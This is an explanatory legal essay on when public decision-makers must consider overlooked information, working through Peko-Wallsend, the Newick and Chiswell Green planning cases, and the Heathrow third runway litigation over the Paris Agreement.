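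Scientific evidence of suffering would not by itself have saved Somerset's ban. In 1997 the National Trust, a charity that owns a great deal of English countryside, banned stag hunting on its land. The Independent's *National Trust drives out stag hunting* reports that its ruling council voted unanimously after a study it had commissioned found that the chase caused the deer extreme suffering and exhaustion. The hunts challenged this ban too, but Farmers Weekly's *Stag hunts drop fight against ban* (1999) reports that they gave up in May 1999, when the Trust was believed to have spent about £250,000 on legal fees. Such a study would have helped Somerset to show that hunting was cruel, but Laws J did not dispute the councillors' sincerity or their view of the facts. They would still have needed to connect the suffering of the deer with the benefit of the area.

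Parliament banned most hunting of wild mammals with dogs in the Hunting Act 2004. Its aim combined preventing unnecessary suffering with the moral view that causing suffering for sport is wrong. Hunting supporters challenged the Act under human rights and European law, but the courts rejected those challenges and accepted the aim as a legitimate democratic one, according to a later judgment published by The National Archives. Members of Parliament could vote on the belief that had moved 26 councillors in Somerset without having to show that the ban would benefit the area around Over Stowey.

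## Information that nobody put before the minister (Peko-Wallsend, Newick and Chiswell Green)

The Somerset councillors knew what stag hunting involved, and the court considered only what the law allowed them to do about it. Claimants sometimes complain instead that an important fact never reached the person who made the decision. It seems harsh to call a minister irrational for ignoring a fact the minister had never heard of, but if ignorance were always a defence, officials could protect a minister by withholding awkward papers. Courts in Australia and England have had to decide how far ignorance excuses an omission, first in a dispute about uranium and later in disputes about housing.

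### A uranium deposit in the wrong corner

The Alligator Rivers region, in Australia's Northern Territory, has the country's richest uranium deposits and is very important to Aboriginal people. Under the Aboriginal Land Rights (Northern Territory) Act 1976, a Commissioner held a public inquiry into each land claim, decided whether the claimed land had traditional owners and reported to the Minister for Aboriginal Affairs. The minister then decided whether to grant the land to a trust for the traditional owners' benefit. After a grant, they could veto further mining.

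*Minister for Aboriginal Affairs v Peko-Wallsend Ltd*, a case note by Wentworth (1986), describes how a mining company damaged its own case. Peko-Wallsend and its partners had found a rich deposit, Ranger 68, in the extreme eastern corner of the Barote block. Peko's witness did not tell the Commissioner, Toohey J, exactly where the deposit was, and gave vague answers suggesting that it lay in the centre. In July 1981 Toohey J recommended a land grant that included the eastern corner. The Act required him to comment on the "detriment" that a grant might cause to other people. He thought the possible harm to Peko was smaller because only its eastern prospects fell within the land, but he did not know that Ranger 68 was one of them.

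Peko urgently told the minister, Senator Baume, where the deposit really was and asked him to leave that land out of the grant. Baume approved the grant but postponed a decision on nine blocks for which Peko had applied for leases. Peko made its case again to Baume's successor. The government changed in March 1983, and a third minister, Mr Holding, took over. His department gave him a summary of the claims awaiting a decision, which did not mention Ranger 68 or anything that Peko had submitted since the inquiry. Relying on that summary, he approved the grant of the remaining blocks.

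Peko persuaded the Full Federal Court to set this decision aside. In 1986 the High Court of Australia, the country's highest court, unanimously dismissed the minister's appeal.

### Mason J's rules

Mason J set out five rules, drawing on *CREEDNZ* and other cases:

1. A claimant must show that the minister was bound to consider the matter, and not merely entitled to.
2. Whether the minister was bound depends on the statute. If its words do not confine the minister's discretion, a judge may still infer a duty from its subject matter, scope and purpose.
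3. A court need not set a decision aside over an omission so insignificant that it could not have materially affected the decision.
4. The minister generally decides how much weight a matter deserves. A court may intervene if a minister gives great weight to something trivial or none to something important, but Mason J preferred to treat such a decision as unreasonable.
5. These rules apply to ministers as well as to other officials, though a statute may allow a minister to consider broader questions of policy.

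An English judge would accept almost all of these rules. They were hard to apply here because the Act told the Commissioner to comment on detriment but did not tell the minister to consider those comments. In a 1982 case, Chief Justice Gibbs had thought that the minister could ignore them, while Brennan J had thought that he could not. In *Peko-Wallsend* the whole court adopted Brennan J's view. Mason J reasoned that Parliament had provided for an analysis of the harm a grant might do so that the minister would not overlook it.

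Detriment was therefore a mandatory consideration. The Commissioner had reported on it, but his report was based on a mistake about where the uranium was. Mason J thought it a "short and logical step" to hold that a minister who must consider a matter must also consider information that corrects or updates it. The case digest *Minister for Aboriginal Affairs and another v Peko-Wallsend Limited and others* quotes his view that nearly every statute of this kind implies a decision based on "the most current material available to the decision-maker". He thought it would be strange if a minister could ignore material with a direct bearing on the justice of the grant and rely instead on something incomplete or misleading.

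Mason J required the minister to consider newer information only where it was significant and concerned a matter that the minister already had to consider. The minister had to consider the location of Ranger 68 because it affected the amount of detriment, which was a mandatory consideration under the Act. A claimant therefore can't require the minister to consider evidence about a matter that the Act leaves optional merely because the evidence is new.

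### The minister's knowledge and the department's

Mr Holding had not seen what Peko sent to his predecessors. Gibbs CJ and Brennan J held that this did not matter, because the law treats a minister as knowing the facts held by the minister's department (constructive knowledge). Mason J seems to have assumed the same thing. Brennan J relied on the English judge Lord Diplock, who wrote in 1980 that the collective knowledge of a department's civil servants counts as the minister's own.

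The court accepted that a minister may rely on a summary, and that officials may leave insignificant facts out of it. But if they omit a material fact that the minister is bound to consider, the decision is unlawful, even if the minister is not at fault. Without some rule of this kind, a decision would be harder to challenge when the minister had been badly briefed. Brennan J called the facts a minister must have in mind "the salient facts which give shape and substance to the matter".

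Brennan J also worried about fairness to the Aboriginal claimants, because Peko had been vague at a public inquiry and had then approached the minister privately, where nobody else could respond. Brennan J held that the minister had to look into such information, and let the other parties respond, only if it was credible, was significant to a mandatory consideration, and came with an adequate reason for not having been produced at the inquiry. Even then, the minister could decide that the information would make no difference if true, for instance because he was deciding on broad grounds of policy.

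Peko had no adequate reason, so on Brennan J's approach Mr Holding could have refused to consider the deposit's true location. But he never made that choice, because his officials had not told him he had it. The grant was invalid, though it would apparently have been valid if the summary had included one more paragraph and he had then deliberately refused to consider the location. *Tesco* draws the same distinction between giving a matter no weight and forgetting it, although here the department forgot it rather than the minister.

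### Two villages and one planning policy

English cases on this point mostly come from planning. If a council refuses permission, the developer can appeal to the Secretary of State. An inspector usually decides the appeal, but the Secretary of State may "recover" it, which means that the inspector reports and the Secretary of State decides. Months can pass between the end of the inquiry and the decision. The Town and Country Planning Act 1990 requires the decision-maker to have regard to "material considerations", and the courts have had to decide whether these include something that emerged during those months but that nobody mentioned.

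In *The Bath Society v Secretary of State for the Environment* (1991), a developer wanted to build flats on a field in Bath. After the inquiry, a different inspector, examining objections to the draft local plan, recommended that the plan show the field as open space. Nobody told the official deciding the appeal, and the Secretary of State granted permission. Glidewell LJ applied Cooke J's words from *CREEDNZ* and held that the recommendation was so obviously material that the Secretary of State had to consider it. The council could easily have passed it on, but Glidewell LJ thought the officials could just as easily have looked up what became of the objection about the field, because the appeal inspector had reported it. He treated the Secretary of State's lack of knowledge as relevant to whether the court should quash the decision, not to whether it was unlawful.

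The facts of *Baroness Cumberlege of Newick v Secretary of State for Communities and Local Government* (2018) were more embarrassing for the government. Newick and Ringmer are villages in the same district of East Sussex. Policy CT1 in the district's development plan confined new building to the land inside boundaries drawn around such settlements. Developers wanted to build houses outside the boundaries of both villages, and the Secretary of State recovered both appeals.

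According to the High Court judgment in National Archives' *Baroness Cumberlege of Newick & Anor v Secretary of State*, the Secretary of State refused permission in the Ringmer appeal on 19 September 2016, on the basis that Policy CT1 was up to date. Nine weeks later, on 23 November, he decided the Newick appeal on the basis that the same policy was out of date. That finding triggered the "tilted balance", a rule of national policy that favours granting permission, and he granted it. He did not consider the Ringmer decision, and nobody involved in the Newick appeal had drawn his attention to it.

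The Newick developer argued that the Secretary of State never has to consider an earlier decision that the parties have not put before him. In the Court of Appeal, Lindblom LJ held that there was no such "absolute rule". Decision-makers have a general duty, which lawyers trace to the House of Lords' *Tameside* decision of 1976, to take reasonable steps to find the information they need to decide correctly. He also agreed with the High Court judge that the position changes when an inquiry closes. Until then, the procedure is designed to make the participants produce everything relevant, so the Secretary of State can normally rely on them. Afterwards no procedure does this, and officials may have to look for themselves.

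Lindblom LJ's test was whether, on the facts of the case, "no reasonable decision-maker would have failed" to consider the earlier decision. The Supreme Court approved this approach in the Heathrow case two years later. He found that three facts, taken together, made it unreasonable to ignore Ringmer:

- Both schemes were for housing in the same district, on sites that the plan had not allocated for it and that lay outside the boundaries in Policy CT1.
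- The Secretary of State had recovered both appeals, which implied that he needed to approach them consistently.
- He had both appeals before him at the same time, and the two decision-making processes largely overlapped.

The court quashed the Newick permission, but the Secretary of State was not bound to refuse it because he had refused Ringmer's. Lindblom himself wrote in a 2014 planning judgment that no principle of law requires like cases always to be decided alike. In *Gladman Developments Limited v Secretary of State*, Lieven (2026) quotes that judgment as a summary of the settled law. The Secretary of State could presumably have reached the same answer on Newick if he had considered the Ringmer decision and explained why he now took a different view of the policy.

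The parties' failure to mention the Ringmer decision did not excuse the minister. That seems right on these facts, because he had made that decision himself and was deciding both appeals at the same time, so he could hardly complain that nobody had told him about it.

### The Green Belt review that nobody sent

Chiswell Green lies near St Albans in the metropolitan Green Belt, a ring of land around London where national policy restricts building and allows "inappropriate" development only in "very special circumstances". Cala Homes wanted to build up to 391 homes on one side of Chiswell Green Lane, with land for a school. Headlands Way wanted to build up to 330 affordable homes for key workers on the other side. The council refused both applications in late 2022, and the developers appealed.

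At the inquiry, in April and May 2023, the parties argued about a two-stage study of the Green Belt by the consultants Sinclair Knight Merz (SKM). Its second stage, from 2014, compared eight areas that the council might release for building and ranked the area containing both sites as the most suitable. It did not recommend releasing the Headlands site, because that part of the area was more sensitive. Inspectors examining an earlier draft local plan had criticised the study's method, so the council commissioned a replacement from the engineering firm Arup. In its closing submissions, the council said the new review would appear shortly.

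The council published it on 16 June 2023, five weeks after the inquiry closed. Arup stated that its work entirely replaced the second stage of SKM's. Arup concluded that the land around each site played an important role in the Green Belt, and that releasing it would harm the Green Belt more widely. The report was useful to anyone opposing the schemes, but nobody sent it to the inspector or the Secretary of State.

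The review did come up in correspondence. In January 2024 the Secretary of State asked the parties about changes to national policy and some housing figures. Headlands' consultant used his reply to point out that Arup no longer favoured the rival site across the lane. Cala answered that the Secretary of State should disregard the remark, or else reopen the inquiry so that Cala could cross-examine on the review. The council asked him to ignore comments that went beyond his questions. Keep Chiswell Green, a residents' group that had opposed both schemes at the inquiry, did not ask him to consider the review either. It had known about the review since at least September 2023 and had commented on it to the council.

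Michael Gove, then Secretary of State, approved both schemes on 22 March 2024. His letter did not mention the Arup review. He agreed with the inspector that the suitability of the area, as SKM had ranked it, was an important consideration, and that the need for housing clearly outweighed the harm to the Green Belt. The council could supply only about 40 per cent of the housing it would need over the next five years.

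### Four propositions from the Court of Appeal

Keep Chiswell Green lost in the High Court for two reasons. Lang J held that the group could not rely on material in court that it had not put before the Secretary of State, and that the Arup review was not obviously material in any case. The Court of Appeal dismissed the group's appeal in July 2025. But Lord Justice Lewis (2025), in *Keep Chiswell Green v Secretary of State*, with whom the other two judges agreed, held that Lang J had been wrong on the first point. He drew four propositions from the cases:

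- A minister may act irrationally, and so unlawfully, by ignoring something that emerged after the inquiry, even if nobody drew attention to it. Bath and Newick are examples, but there is no fixed rule about when this will be so.
- The question is always whether the matter was so obviously material that it was irrational to leave it out. It may be "highly relevant" that a party knew about the matter. It may also be relevant that the minister did not know, and could not reasonably have found out.
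- A court can still refuse permission to bring the claim, or refuse to quash the decision. It might do so if the claimant knew about the matter and kept quiet for tactical reasons.
- Claimants generally can't raise points in court that they could have raised at the inquiry, but this does not bar a claim about material that appeared only after the inquiry had closed.

Lang J had also reasoned against the residents that the inquiry would have to reopen if they won. Lewis LJ pointed out that the inquiry rules require this only if the new evidence makes the Secretary of State disagree with the inspector's recommendation. Evidence strong enough to do that is all the more important for him to see.

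The residents still lost, because they had to show that the review was obviously material. Lewis LJ gave three main reasons why it was not. Arup had advised on which land the council might release through a future local plan, whereas the Secretary of State had to decide whether the benefits of two particular schemes outweighed the harm. The plan was at an early stage, and no independent examiner had tested Arup's conclusions. And the council, which had commissioned the review and opposed both schemes, had never suggested that the Secretary of State should consider it.

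The residents had a good answer to the first two reasons. SKM had also been advising on a local plan, which the council withdrew after inspectors criticised SKM's study. The inspector and Mr Gove still both treated SKM's ranking as important. If an old study that the council had abandoned was worth considering, it is not obvious why its replacement was not.

Lewis LJ replied that the inspector had not really relied on SKM's ranking. The inspector had said that it could not be "directly applied" to the appeals, had assessed the harm at each site himself, and had used SKM's work at most as a check. He had then given the harm substantial weight in both cases. This reply is persuasive, since Arup's findings could have added little to a decision that already accepted serious harm to the Green Belt. Its weak point is that Mr Gove's letter did call the ranking important, which would have caused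 him more difficulty if the harm had been disputed.

### Does a matter have to be a "gamechanger"?

The residents' barrister argued that the Secretary of State had to consider the review because it was realistically capable of changing his decision. Two High Court judgments, from 2022 and 2023, used similar wording. Lewis LJ rejected this approach because the Supreme Court had made irrationality the test in 2020. He added that, put simply, a new matter "must be a gamechanger".

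The day after the judgment, the Administrative Court Blog described it as "an arguable gloss on the relevant test", meaning that the judge may have altered the test while claiming to apply it. Inner Temple Library's *A Gloss on the Friends of the Earth test* (2025) reproduces the opening of the blog's post.

This point has some merit. "Gamechanger" suggests a matter that would have altered the result, whereas irrationality concerns whether a reasonable decision-maker could have left the matter out. A reasonable person may insist on reading a safety report before approving a project, even while fully expecting to approve it afterwards. If a claimant has to show that the report would have changed the outcome, the court must consider, when deciding whether the approval was lawful, a question that it used to leave until it considered a remedy.

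But *Cumberlege* makes that strict reading difficult. The Secretary of State might well have reread his Ringmer decision, explained why he had changed his mind about Policy CT1, and still allowed the Newick scheme. Lindblom LJ did not ask the residents to prove otherwise, and Lewis LJ treated the case as correct. Lewis LJ also stated his conclusion in terms of irrationality, both in his reasons and at the end of the judgment. "Gamechanger" is therefore best read as a vivid way of saying that the test is hard to meet. A Court of Appeal judge could not have replaced the Supreme Court's test. Lawyers for public bodies will still quote the word, and there is some danger that judges will start asking whether a matter was a gamechanger instead of whether it was irrational to ignore it.

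His treatment of silence may matter more. He wrote that a party's failure to pass on material it knew about is likely to be a "powerful indicator" that the material does not count. In the Bath case, Glidewell LJ had considered the council's silence only when deciding whether to quash. Under the newer approach, a claimant whose allies stayed quiet may lose before the court reaches that question.

### Signs that a matter is obvious

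Courts look first at how closely the material bears on the question the decision-maker has to answer. The location of Ranger 68 bore directly on the detriment a grant would cause, and the Ringmer decision settled the status of the policy on which the Newick appeal depended. The Arup review covered the relevant land but addressed a different question. A document is therefore not a mandatory consideration merely because it concerns the same place or subject as the decision. In the riverside factory example, a new flood map of the site would be hard to ignore, but a study of where the county should put its factories over the next twenty years would probably be optional, even if it mentioned the site.

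It also helps the claimant if the material is settled. The Ringmer decision was final, and Peko's information about its own deposit was apparently not in dispute, whereas the Arup review still had to go through consultation and independent examination. But finality is not essential. The council accepted the recommendation about the field only about four weeks after the Secretary of State allowed the Bath appeal. That recommendation did, however, come from an inspector who had held an inquiry into the objections, and Arup's conclusions had not been tested in that way. A draft or a consultant's opinion can be obviously material, but the claimant will need some other reason why no reasonable official could have left it out.

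The last sign is whether people who knew of the material said nothing about it, and its value depends on why they kept quiet. The St Albans council had lawyers and good reason to use the Arup review if it thought the review would help. Its silence is fairly good evidence that the review was not obviously decisive, although the council may have been reluctant to mention the review because, as Cala had pointed out, it contradicted concessions made by the council's own side at the inquiry. The residents said they had not realised that they could send in new material. Lang J did not accept this as an excuse, but it explains their silence without suggesting that they thought the review unimportant.

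A party's failure to raise a matter counts for much less when the decision-maker already has the information. Peko had told two ministers about the deposit, and the department failed to tell the third. In the Newick appeal, nobody needed to tell the Secretary of State about a decision he had signed off himself. A public body that has commissioned or published a warning will therefore find it harder to plead ignorance than one that would have had to find the warning in someone else's files.

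## Heathrow's third runway and the Paris Agreement (2018–2020)

Lewis LJ took the test he applied at Chiswell Green from the Supreme Court's 2020 ruling on a third runway at Heathrow. The government had ratified the Paris Agreement, the 2015 treaty on climate change, and the Transport Secretary's officials knew about it. The parties disputed whether the minister had to take the treaty into account when he adopted a national policy in favour of the runway. In May 2019 the Divisional Court, a High Court bench of two judges, refused permission for the claim, which it thought too weak. In February 2020 the Court of Appeal accepted the claim and deprived the policy of legal effect. That December, five Supreme Court justices unanimously reversed the Court of Appeal.

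### A policy first, then an application

The government blamed the slow approval of Heathrow's Terminal 5 partly on the lack of a clear national policy on airports, because the planning inquiry spent a long time debating whether the country needed more capacity. The Planning Act 2008 therefore splits decisions about major infrastructure into two stages. A minister first adopts, or "designates", a national policy statement after public consultation and scrutiny in Parliament. A developer then applies for a development consent order to build a particular scheme. The minister who decides that application may disregard objections to the merits of the policy, and must follow the policy statement unless an exception applies, for instance where following it would breach the UK's international obligations or where the scheme's harm would outweigh its benefits. Opponents of the runway therefore had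 good reason to challenge the policy itself, and the Act gave them six weeks to do so.

Section 5(8) of the Act required the reasons for a policy statement to explain how it "takes account of Government policy" on climate change. Section 10 required the minister to have regard to the desirability of mitigating and adapting to climate change. Climate change was therefore a mandatory consideration. But the Act was passed seven years before the Paris Agreement, so the courts had to decide whether the duty to consider climate change included a duty to consider the agreement.

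States adopted the Paris Agreement on 12 December 2015, and two days later the UK government accepted an independent commission's case for one new runway in south-east England. It chose a new north-west runway at Heathrow in October 2016 and ratified the treaty about three weeks later. The House of Commons approved the Airports National Policy Statement by 415 votes to 119 on 25 June 2018, and the Transport Secretary designated it the next day.

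The parties to the Paris Agreement aim to hold global warming "well below" 2°C and to pursue a limit of 1.5°C. In 2018 the UK's Climate Change Act 2008 still required a cut in carbon emissions of at least 80 per cent from 1990 levels by 2050, a figure Parliament had based on a goal of about 2°C. In October 2016 the Committee on Climate Change, an independent body that advises on these targets, told the government that the agreement was more ambitious than the existing target, but advised, "Do not set new UK emissions targets now". By January 2018 the committee thought that the agreement would probably require a tougher target, and it invited the government to ask again after a United Nations scientific report due later that year. So when the Transport Secretary designated the policy, his advisers knew that the target might be tightened but not by how much.

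Twelve days before the designation, the committee's chair and deputy chair wrote to the Transport Secretary to express surprise that he had not mentioned the Climate Change Act targets or the Paris Agreement when he presented the policy to the Commons. He replied that the government remained committed to its climate target, and that under the new policy it could refuse consent for a runway that would materially affect its ability to meet that target.

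### Unarguable in one court, unlawful in the next

In the Divisional Court, the Transport Secretary accepted that he had taken into account only the Climate Change Act targets and not the Paris Agreement. His barrister argued that this was lawful because the Planning Act required a minister to ignore international commitments unless the Act mentioned them. If that was wrong, he argued that the minister was free to consider them or leave them out.

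Hickinbottom LJ and Holgate J rejected the argument that the minister had to ignore international commitments, but agreed that he could choose whether to consider them. They started from Simon Brown LJ's three groups in *Fewings* and found nothing in the Planning Act that required or forbade a minister to consider such commitments. The Paris Agreement was therefore a permissible consideration, and they would intervene only if leaving it out had been irrational. They held that this was not even arguable, because the government was already working out whether and how to change its domestic targets, the minister could review the policy if the science changed, and the question would come up again when the airport applied for consent.

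Nine months later the Court of Appeal disagreed. In *R (Friends of the Earth) v Secretary of State for Transport*, Lindblom, Singh and Haddon-Cave (2020) described the political debate about the runway as "none of the court's business" and rejected most of the objectors' complaints. But they held that the government's commitment to the Paris Agreement was part of its policy, so section 5(8) required the minister to explain how he had taken it into account, which he had not done.

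The Court of Appeal also found a breach of section 10, because the Transport Secretary had accepted legal advice that he was not allowed to consider Paris and so had never asked himself whether to consider it. The court held that if he had asked, the only reasonable answer would have been that the treaty was so obviously material that it was irrational to leave it out. This was the same demanding test as in Newick, where Lindblom LJ had given the judgment two years earlier. The Divisional Court and the Court of Appeal agreed that Paris was a permissible consideration and that irrationality was the test, but they reached opposite results.

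The Court of Appeal declared that the policy had no legal effect until the Transport Secretary had reviewed it. The court said it had not ruled out a third runway or found that a policy supporting one was necessarily incompatible with the Paris Agreement. The Transport Secretary did not appeal or oppose the remedy, but Heathrow Airport Ltd, which had already invested large sums in the scheme, appealed.

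In *Did the Court of Appeal ‘Kill Off’ the Heathrow Third Runway?*, the Oxford administrative lawyer Joanna Bell defended the judges against the charge of overreach. She argued that they had simply interpreted duties in an Act of Parliament, without asking whether they wanted a runway. This is a good defence of the ruling on section 5(8), where the dispute was over the meaning of two words. It is less convincing for section 10, where the judges also decided what every reasonable minister would have had to consider.

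### "Obviously material" becomes a test of irrationality

In *R (on the application of Friends of the Earth Ltd and others)* (2020), Lords Hodge and Sales wrote for all five justices. The parties agreed on the basic legal approach, which the judgment sets out in paragraphs 116 to 121.

The justices quoted Simon Brown LJ's three groups and Cooke J's exception for matters that a decision-maker must consider even though the statute does not identify them. They treated the exception as part of the permissible group. To decide whether a permissible matter is "so obviously material" that the decision-maker must consider it, a court applies the *Wednesbury* irrationality test, as Lindblom LJ had done in the Newick case.

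The justices relied on three earlier decisions in which the UK's highest court had already rejected some easier arguments for claimants. In *R (Hurst) v London Northern District Coroner* (2007), Lord Brown considered unincorporated treaties, which the state has ratified but Parliament has not made part of domestic law. An official exercising a discretion may usually take such a treaty into account, but does not act unlawfully by leaving it out. In *R (Corner House Research) v Director of the Serious Fraud Office* (2008), Lord Bingham applied the same strict test to a decision-maker who never thinks about an optional matter. In the Samuel Smith case, decided ten months before the Heathrow judgment, the Supreme Court rejected the looser English approach to omissions.

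*Hurst* was the most awkward of the three for the objectors. Governments ratify treaties but Parliament makes domestic law, so if ratification alone made a treaty a mandatory consideration, ministers could change what every council and regulator had to consider by making an agreement with other states. Lord Brown's point, however, was that a treaty is not mandatory merely because it is a treaty. A claimant may still argue that its content is obviously material to a particular decision.

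### Never thinking of a matter, and giving it no weight

In paragraphs 120 and 121 the justices distinguished two ways in which a permissible consideration can have no effect on a decision. In the first, the decision-maker never thinks of it, and the decision is lawful unless the consideration was so obviously material that it was irrational to overlook it. They added that officials need not work through everything that might conceivably be relevant and consciously reject each item.

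In other cases the decision-maker considers the matter and decides to give it no weight, which is also lawful unless that decision is irrational. For this point the justices relied on Lord Hoffmann's speech in *Tesco*, the case about the Witney superstore.

The test is irrationality whether an official never thought of a matter or considered it and set it aside. An official who never thought of it has no reasons for leaving it out, so the judge can only ask whether it was so prominent that any reasonable official would have noticed it. An official who set it aside will usually have reasons, and the claimant has to attack those, which is hard when a minister acted on expert advice. But a minister who considers a minor risk and dismisses it for a foolish reason could, at least in theory, be in a worse position than one who never thought about it.

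David Wolfe, the barrister for Friends of the Earth, argued that the case was neither kind, because the Transport Secretary had wrongly believed that the law barred him from considering the Paris Agreement. The Court of Appeal had agreed.

### Why the objectors lost on the facts

As evidence of the mistake, Wolfe pointed out that the Transport Secretary's barrister had argued in the Divisional Court that the Act required ministers to ignore international commitments. The justices replied that a barrister's legal argument is not evidence of what a client did. Barristers commonly make alternative arguments, and a minister who would have been entitled to ignore the Paris Agreement may still have considered it.

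The evidence came from two people who had worked on the policy. Caroline Low, who ran the department's airport capacity programme, stated that her team had followed the Committee on Climate Change's advice. It had treated existing domestic law as the right basis for assessing the runway's carbon emissions, and had thought it inappropriate "at this stage" to consider other targets that Paris might lead to. Ursula Stevenson, the consultant who led the environmental assessment, gave a similar account. The justices concluded that the Transport Secretary, through his officials, had asked whether to go beyond the domestic targets and had decided not to. The case was therefore about weight, and the justices gave several reasons for finding his decision rational:

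- The Paris Agreement did not bind any state to achieve the temperature goals on its own. It bound each state to an emissions pledge, and the pledge that covered the UK was the European Union's, a 40 per cent cut from 1990 levels by 2030. The UK's carbon budgets, which limit emissions over five-year periods, were already stricter, at 50 per cent for 2023–2027 and 57 per cent for 2028–2032.
- The independent expert committee had advised the government not to change its targets yet.
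- The airport could not build the runway without a consent order, and the policy required the minister to judge that application against the carbon targets in force at the time. Both sides agreed on this.
- If the policy turned out to conflict with the UK's obligations under Paris, the minister could amend it.
- The three schemes on the commission's shortlist, two at Heathrow and one at Gatwick, would have produced broadly similar emissions. Paris could therefore not help anyone choose between them, and was relevant only to whether there should be any expansion at all. The objectors did not argue that it was irrational to find a need for more capacity.

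The later consent stage seems the most important of these. The committee's 2016 advice was nearly two years old when the minister designated the policy, and the committee had since warned that the target would probably have to change. If the policy had settled the runway's emissions for good, relying on the old target would have been much harder to defend.

The justices were also fairly generous to the department about what it had considered. The minister had conceded in the Divisional Court that he did not take Paris into account, but the justices thought the concession "masks somewhat" what had happened, because he had applied targets that already covered the UK's binding obligations under the treaty. This is a good answer on those obligations, but the objectors cared more about the temperature goals, and on those the officials had in substance decided to wait.

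The objectors also complained that the environmental report published for consultation did not mention the Paris Agreement. European Union law required the report to cover relevant international objectives, but only so far as the minister reasonably thought necessary. The justices again applied the irrationality test. They feared that a stricter approach would lead officials to defensively include everything they could think of, and that the public "would be drowned in unhelpful detail".

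### Warming that nobody could measure

Friends of the Earth also complained that the policy did not properly address two of the runway's effects on the climate. One was carbon dioxide emitted after 2050, the year of the statutory target. The department had estimated the airport's emissions up to 2085–86, but had not judged the post-2050 figures against any target because none existed. The justices held that it was rational not to guess what future targets would be.

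Aircraft also affect the climate through nitrogen oxides, soot and condensation trails, which can spread into cloud. The department's own assessment accepted that these impacts were likely to be "highly significant" and might be as large as the effect of the carbon dioxide. It left them out of the calculation because scientists could not yet quantify them reliably.

The Court of Appeal had found both omissions unlawful, but the Supreme Court found neither irrational. As UKSC Blog's *R (on the application of Friends of the Earth Ltd and others)* (2020) notes, the department was still working out how to deal with the non-carbon effects when the minister designated the policy. The expert committee had advised the airports commission to plan capacity around the carbon dioxide target. The department had undertaken to keep the matter under review, and expected the airport to assess these effects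 when it designed the scheme in detail.

This ruling is the most helpful in the case to an official who faces a potentially large harm that nobody can measure, but it does not mean that officials may ignore such a harm. The department had described the effect and its possible size, explained why it had left the effect out of the figures, and identified a later stage at which somebody would have to deal with it. Its defence would have been much weaker if it had done none of this.

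### The question left open in paragraph 134

The justices left open whether it would have been unlawful for the Transport Secretary never to think of the Paris Agreement, since he had considered it. In paragraph 134 they called this "not a straightforward issue" and noted that they had heard no argument on it. The case is therefore not authority for the view that a minister may overlook a major treaty relevant to a decision. The justices also did not endorse the Court of Appeal's view that the Agreement was obviously material.

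A minister who really had overlooked the Paris Agreement would rely on *Hurst*, and could add that Parliament had already decided, in the Climate Change Act, how the UK should respond to international developments on climate. That Act allows the government to change the 2050 target when international law or policy changes, but only after taking advice from the Committee on Climate Change and obtaining Parliament's approval. A minister who applies the current target is arguably doing what Parliament intended.

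The objectors' best answer would rest on the duty to consider up-to-date information, whatever the treaty's legal force. In *Peko-Wallsend*, the Australian uranium case, Mason J held that a minister who must consider a matter must also consider significant information that updates it. Section 10 required the Transport Secretary to consider the desirability of mitigating climate change. Paris, and the science that led to it, had arguably changed how much mitigation was desirable, so a minister who did not know this would have been relying on outdated information. Friends of the Earth made a similar argument in the Divisional Court. The judges read section 10 together with the Climate Change Act, which Parliament had passed on the same day, and rejected the argument.

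Which side should win is unclear and might depend on the decision. It would be easier to justify leaving Paris out of a decision about resurfacing a car park than one about a runway that would operate into the 2080s. A department can also avoid the question with little effort if its officials record that they considered the treaty and explain why they are not going beyond existing targets. A court will then treat the case as one about weight, and the department will probably win unless the explanation is irrational.

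### What counts as "Government policy"

Section 5(8) of the Act expressly required the minister to explain how the runway policy took account of government policy on climate change. The objectors therefore only had to show that the government's commitment to the Paris Agreement was "Government policy", not that it was obviously material.

They relied mainly on two ministers' statements in the House of Commons in March 2016. Andrea Leadsom, the energy minister, said the government believed it would need to put the Paris goal of net zero emissions (removing as much greenhouse gas from the air as is emitted) into UK law, and that the question was "not whether, but how". Ten days later Amber Rudd, the Energy and Climate Change Secretary, gave a similar answer. The Court of Appeal had given "Government policy" its ordinary meaning and held that these statements, together with ratification, were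 enough to meet it.

The Supreme Court read the phrase more narrowly. Section 5(8) is meant to make a policy statement reasonably consistent with the government's established climate policies, so officials have to be able to identify those policies. The justices took the phrase to mean primarily formal written statements that the relevant departments have cleared across government. They did not believe Parliament had meant to set "a bear trap for ministers" by making civil servants search parliamentary debates and press statements for anything a minister had said that might count.

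They accepted that a less formal statement might count in exceptional circumstances, but it would at least have to be clear, unambiguous and "devoid of relevant qualification". They borrowed this standard from the law of legitimate expectations, under which a court may hold a public body to a promise. Leadsom's and Rudd's statements did not meet it, and showed only that the government was still developing a policy. Neither mentioned the temperature goals, and both left open how the government would put net zero into law. Leadsom also said there was "an important set of questions to be answered" first.

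In the Supreme Court, no party still argued that ratification was enough, but the justices explained why it was not. Ratifying a treaty creates obligations towards other states that last even if the government changes, but it does not commit ministers to anything in domestic law. It also leaves uncertain what laws the government will ask Parliament to pass, so it could not meet the standard of clarity.

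The airport argued for an even narrower reading, under which the statutory carbon target was the government's only possible policy on the subject until Parliament changed it. The justices rejected this too. If the government had announced by June 2018 that it would ask Parliament for a specified new target, the Transport Secretary could have recorded that in the policy statement as government policy. A plan to change the law can therefore count as government policy if it is settled, but not if it is only a general intention. The government did not change the target to net zero until June 2019, which was a year too late to help the objectors' case.

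### Did the Supreme Court defer too much?

In *The Heathrow Airport Case Revisited*, the energy lawyer James MacDuff called the Supreme Court's decision a "resounding retreat" to a more deferential approach. That description fits the reading of section 5(8), where the justices replaced a broad meaning with a narrow one. The retreat on section 10 is easy to exaggerate, because both courts used the same irrationality test and disagreed mainly about what the officials had done.

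Joanna Bell returned to the case in 2023 with Elizabeth Fisher, an Oxford professor of environmental law. *The Heathrow Case in the Supreme Court* argues that the justices paid too little attention to the kind of legislation they were interpreting. No single department can deal with climate change, so transport ministers have to act consistently with other parts of government. Bell and Fisher see section 5(8) as Parliament's attempt to secure this. They note that the 2007 White Paper that led to the Act said policy statements would show how they had integrated other policies, including "any relevant domestic and international policy commitments". On the Supreme Court's reading, a minister can disregard a major reform that another department is about to make.

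The best reply comes from the clause's history. Section 5(8) was not in the Bill as introduced in the Commons. The Divisional Court found that the government added it in the House of Lords because members of both Houses wanted ministers to consider climate change, and the targets in the Climate Change Act, when drawing up policy statements. This suggests that Parliament was more concerned with the statutory targets than with every international commitment, and it makes the White Paper a weaker guide to the clause's meaning. Bell and Fisher are still right that the justices' definition requires little coordination.

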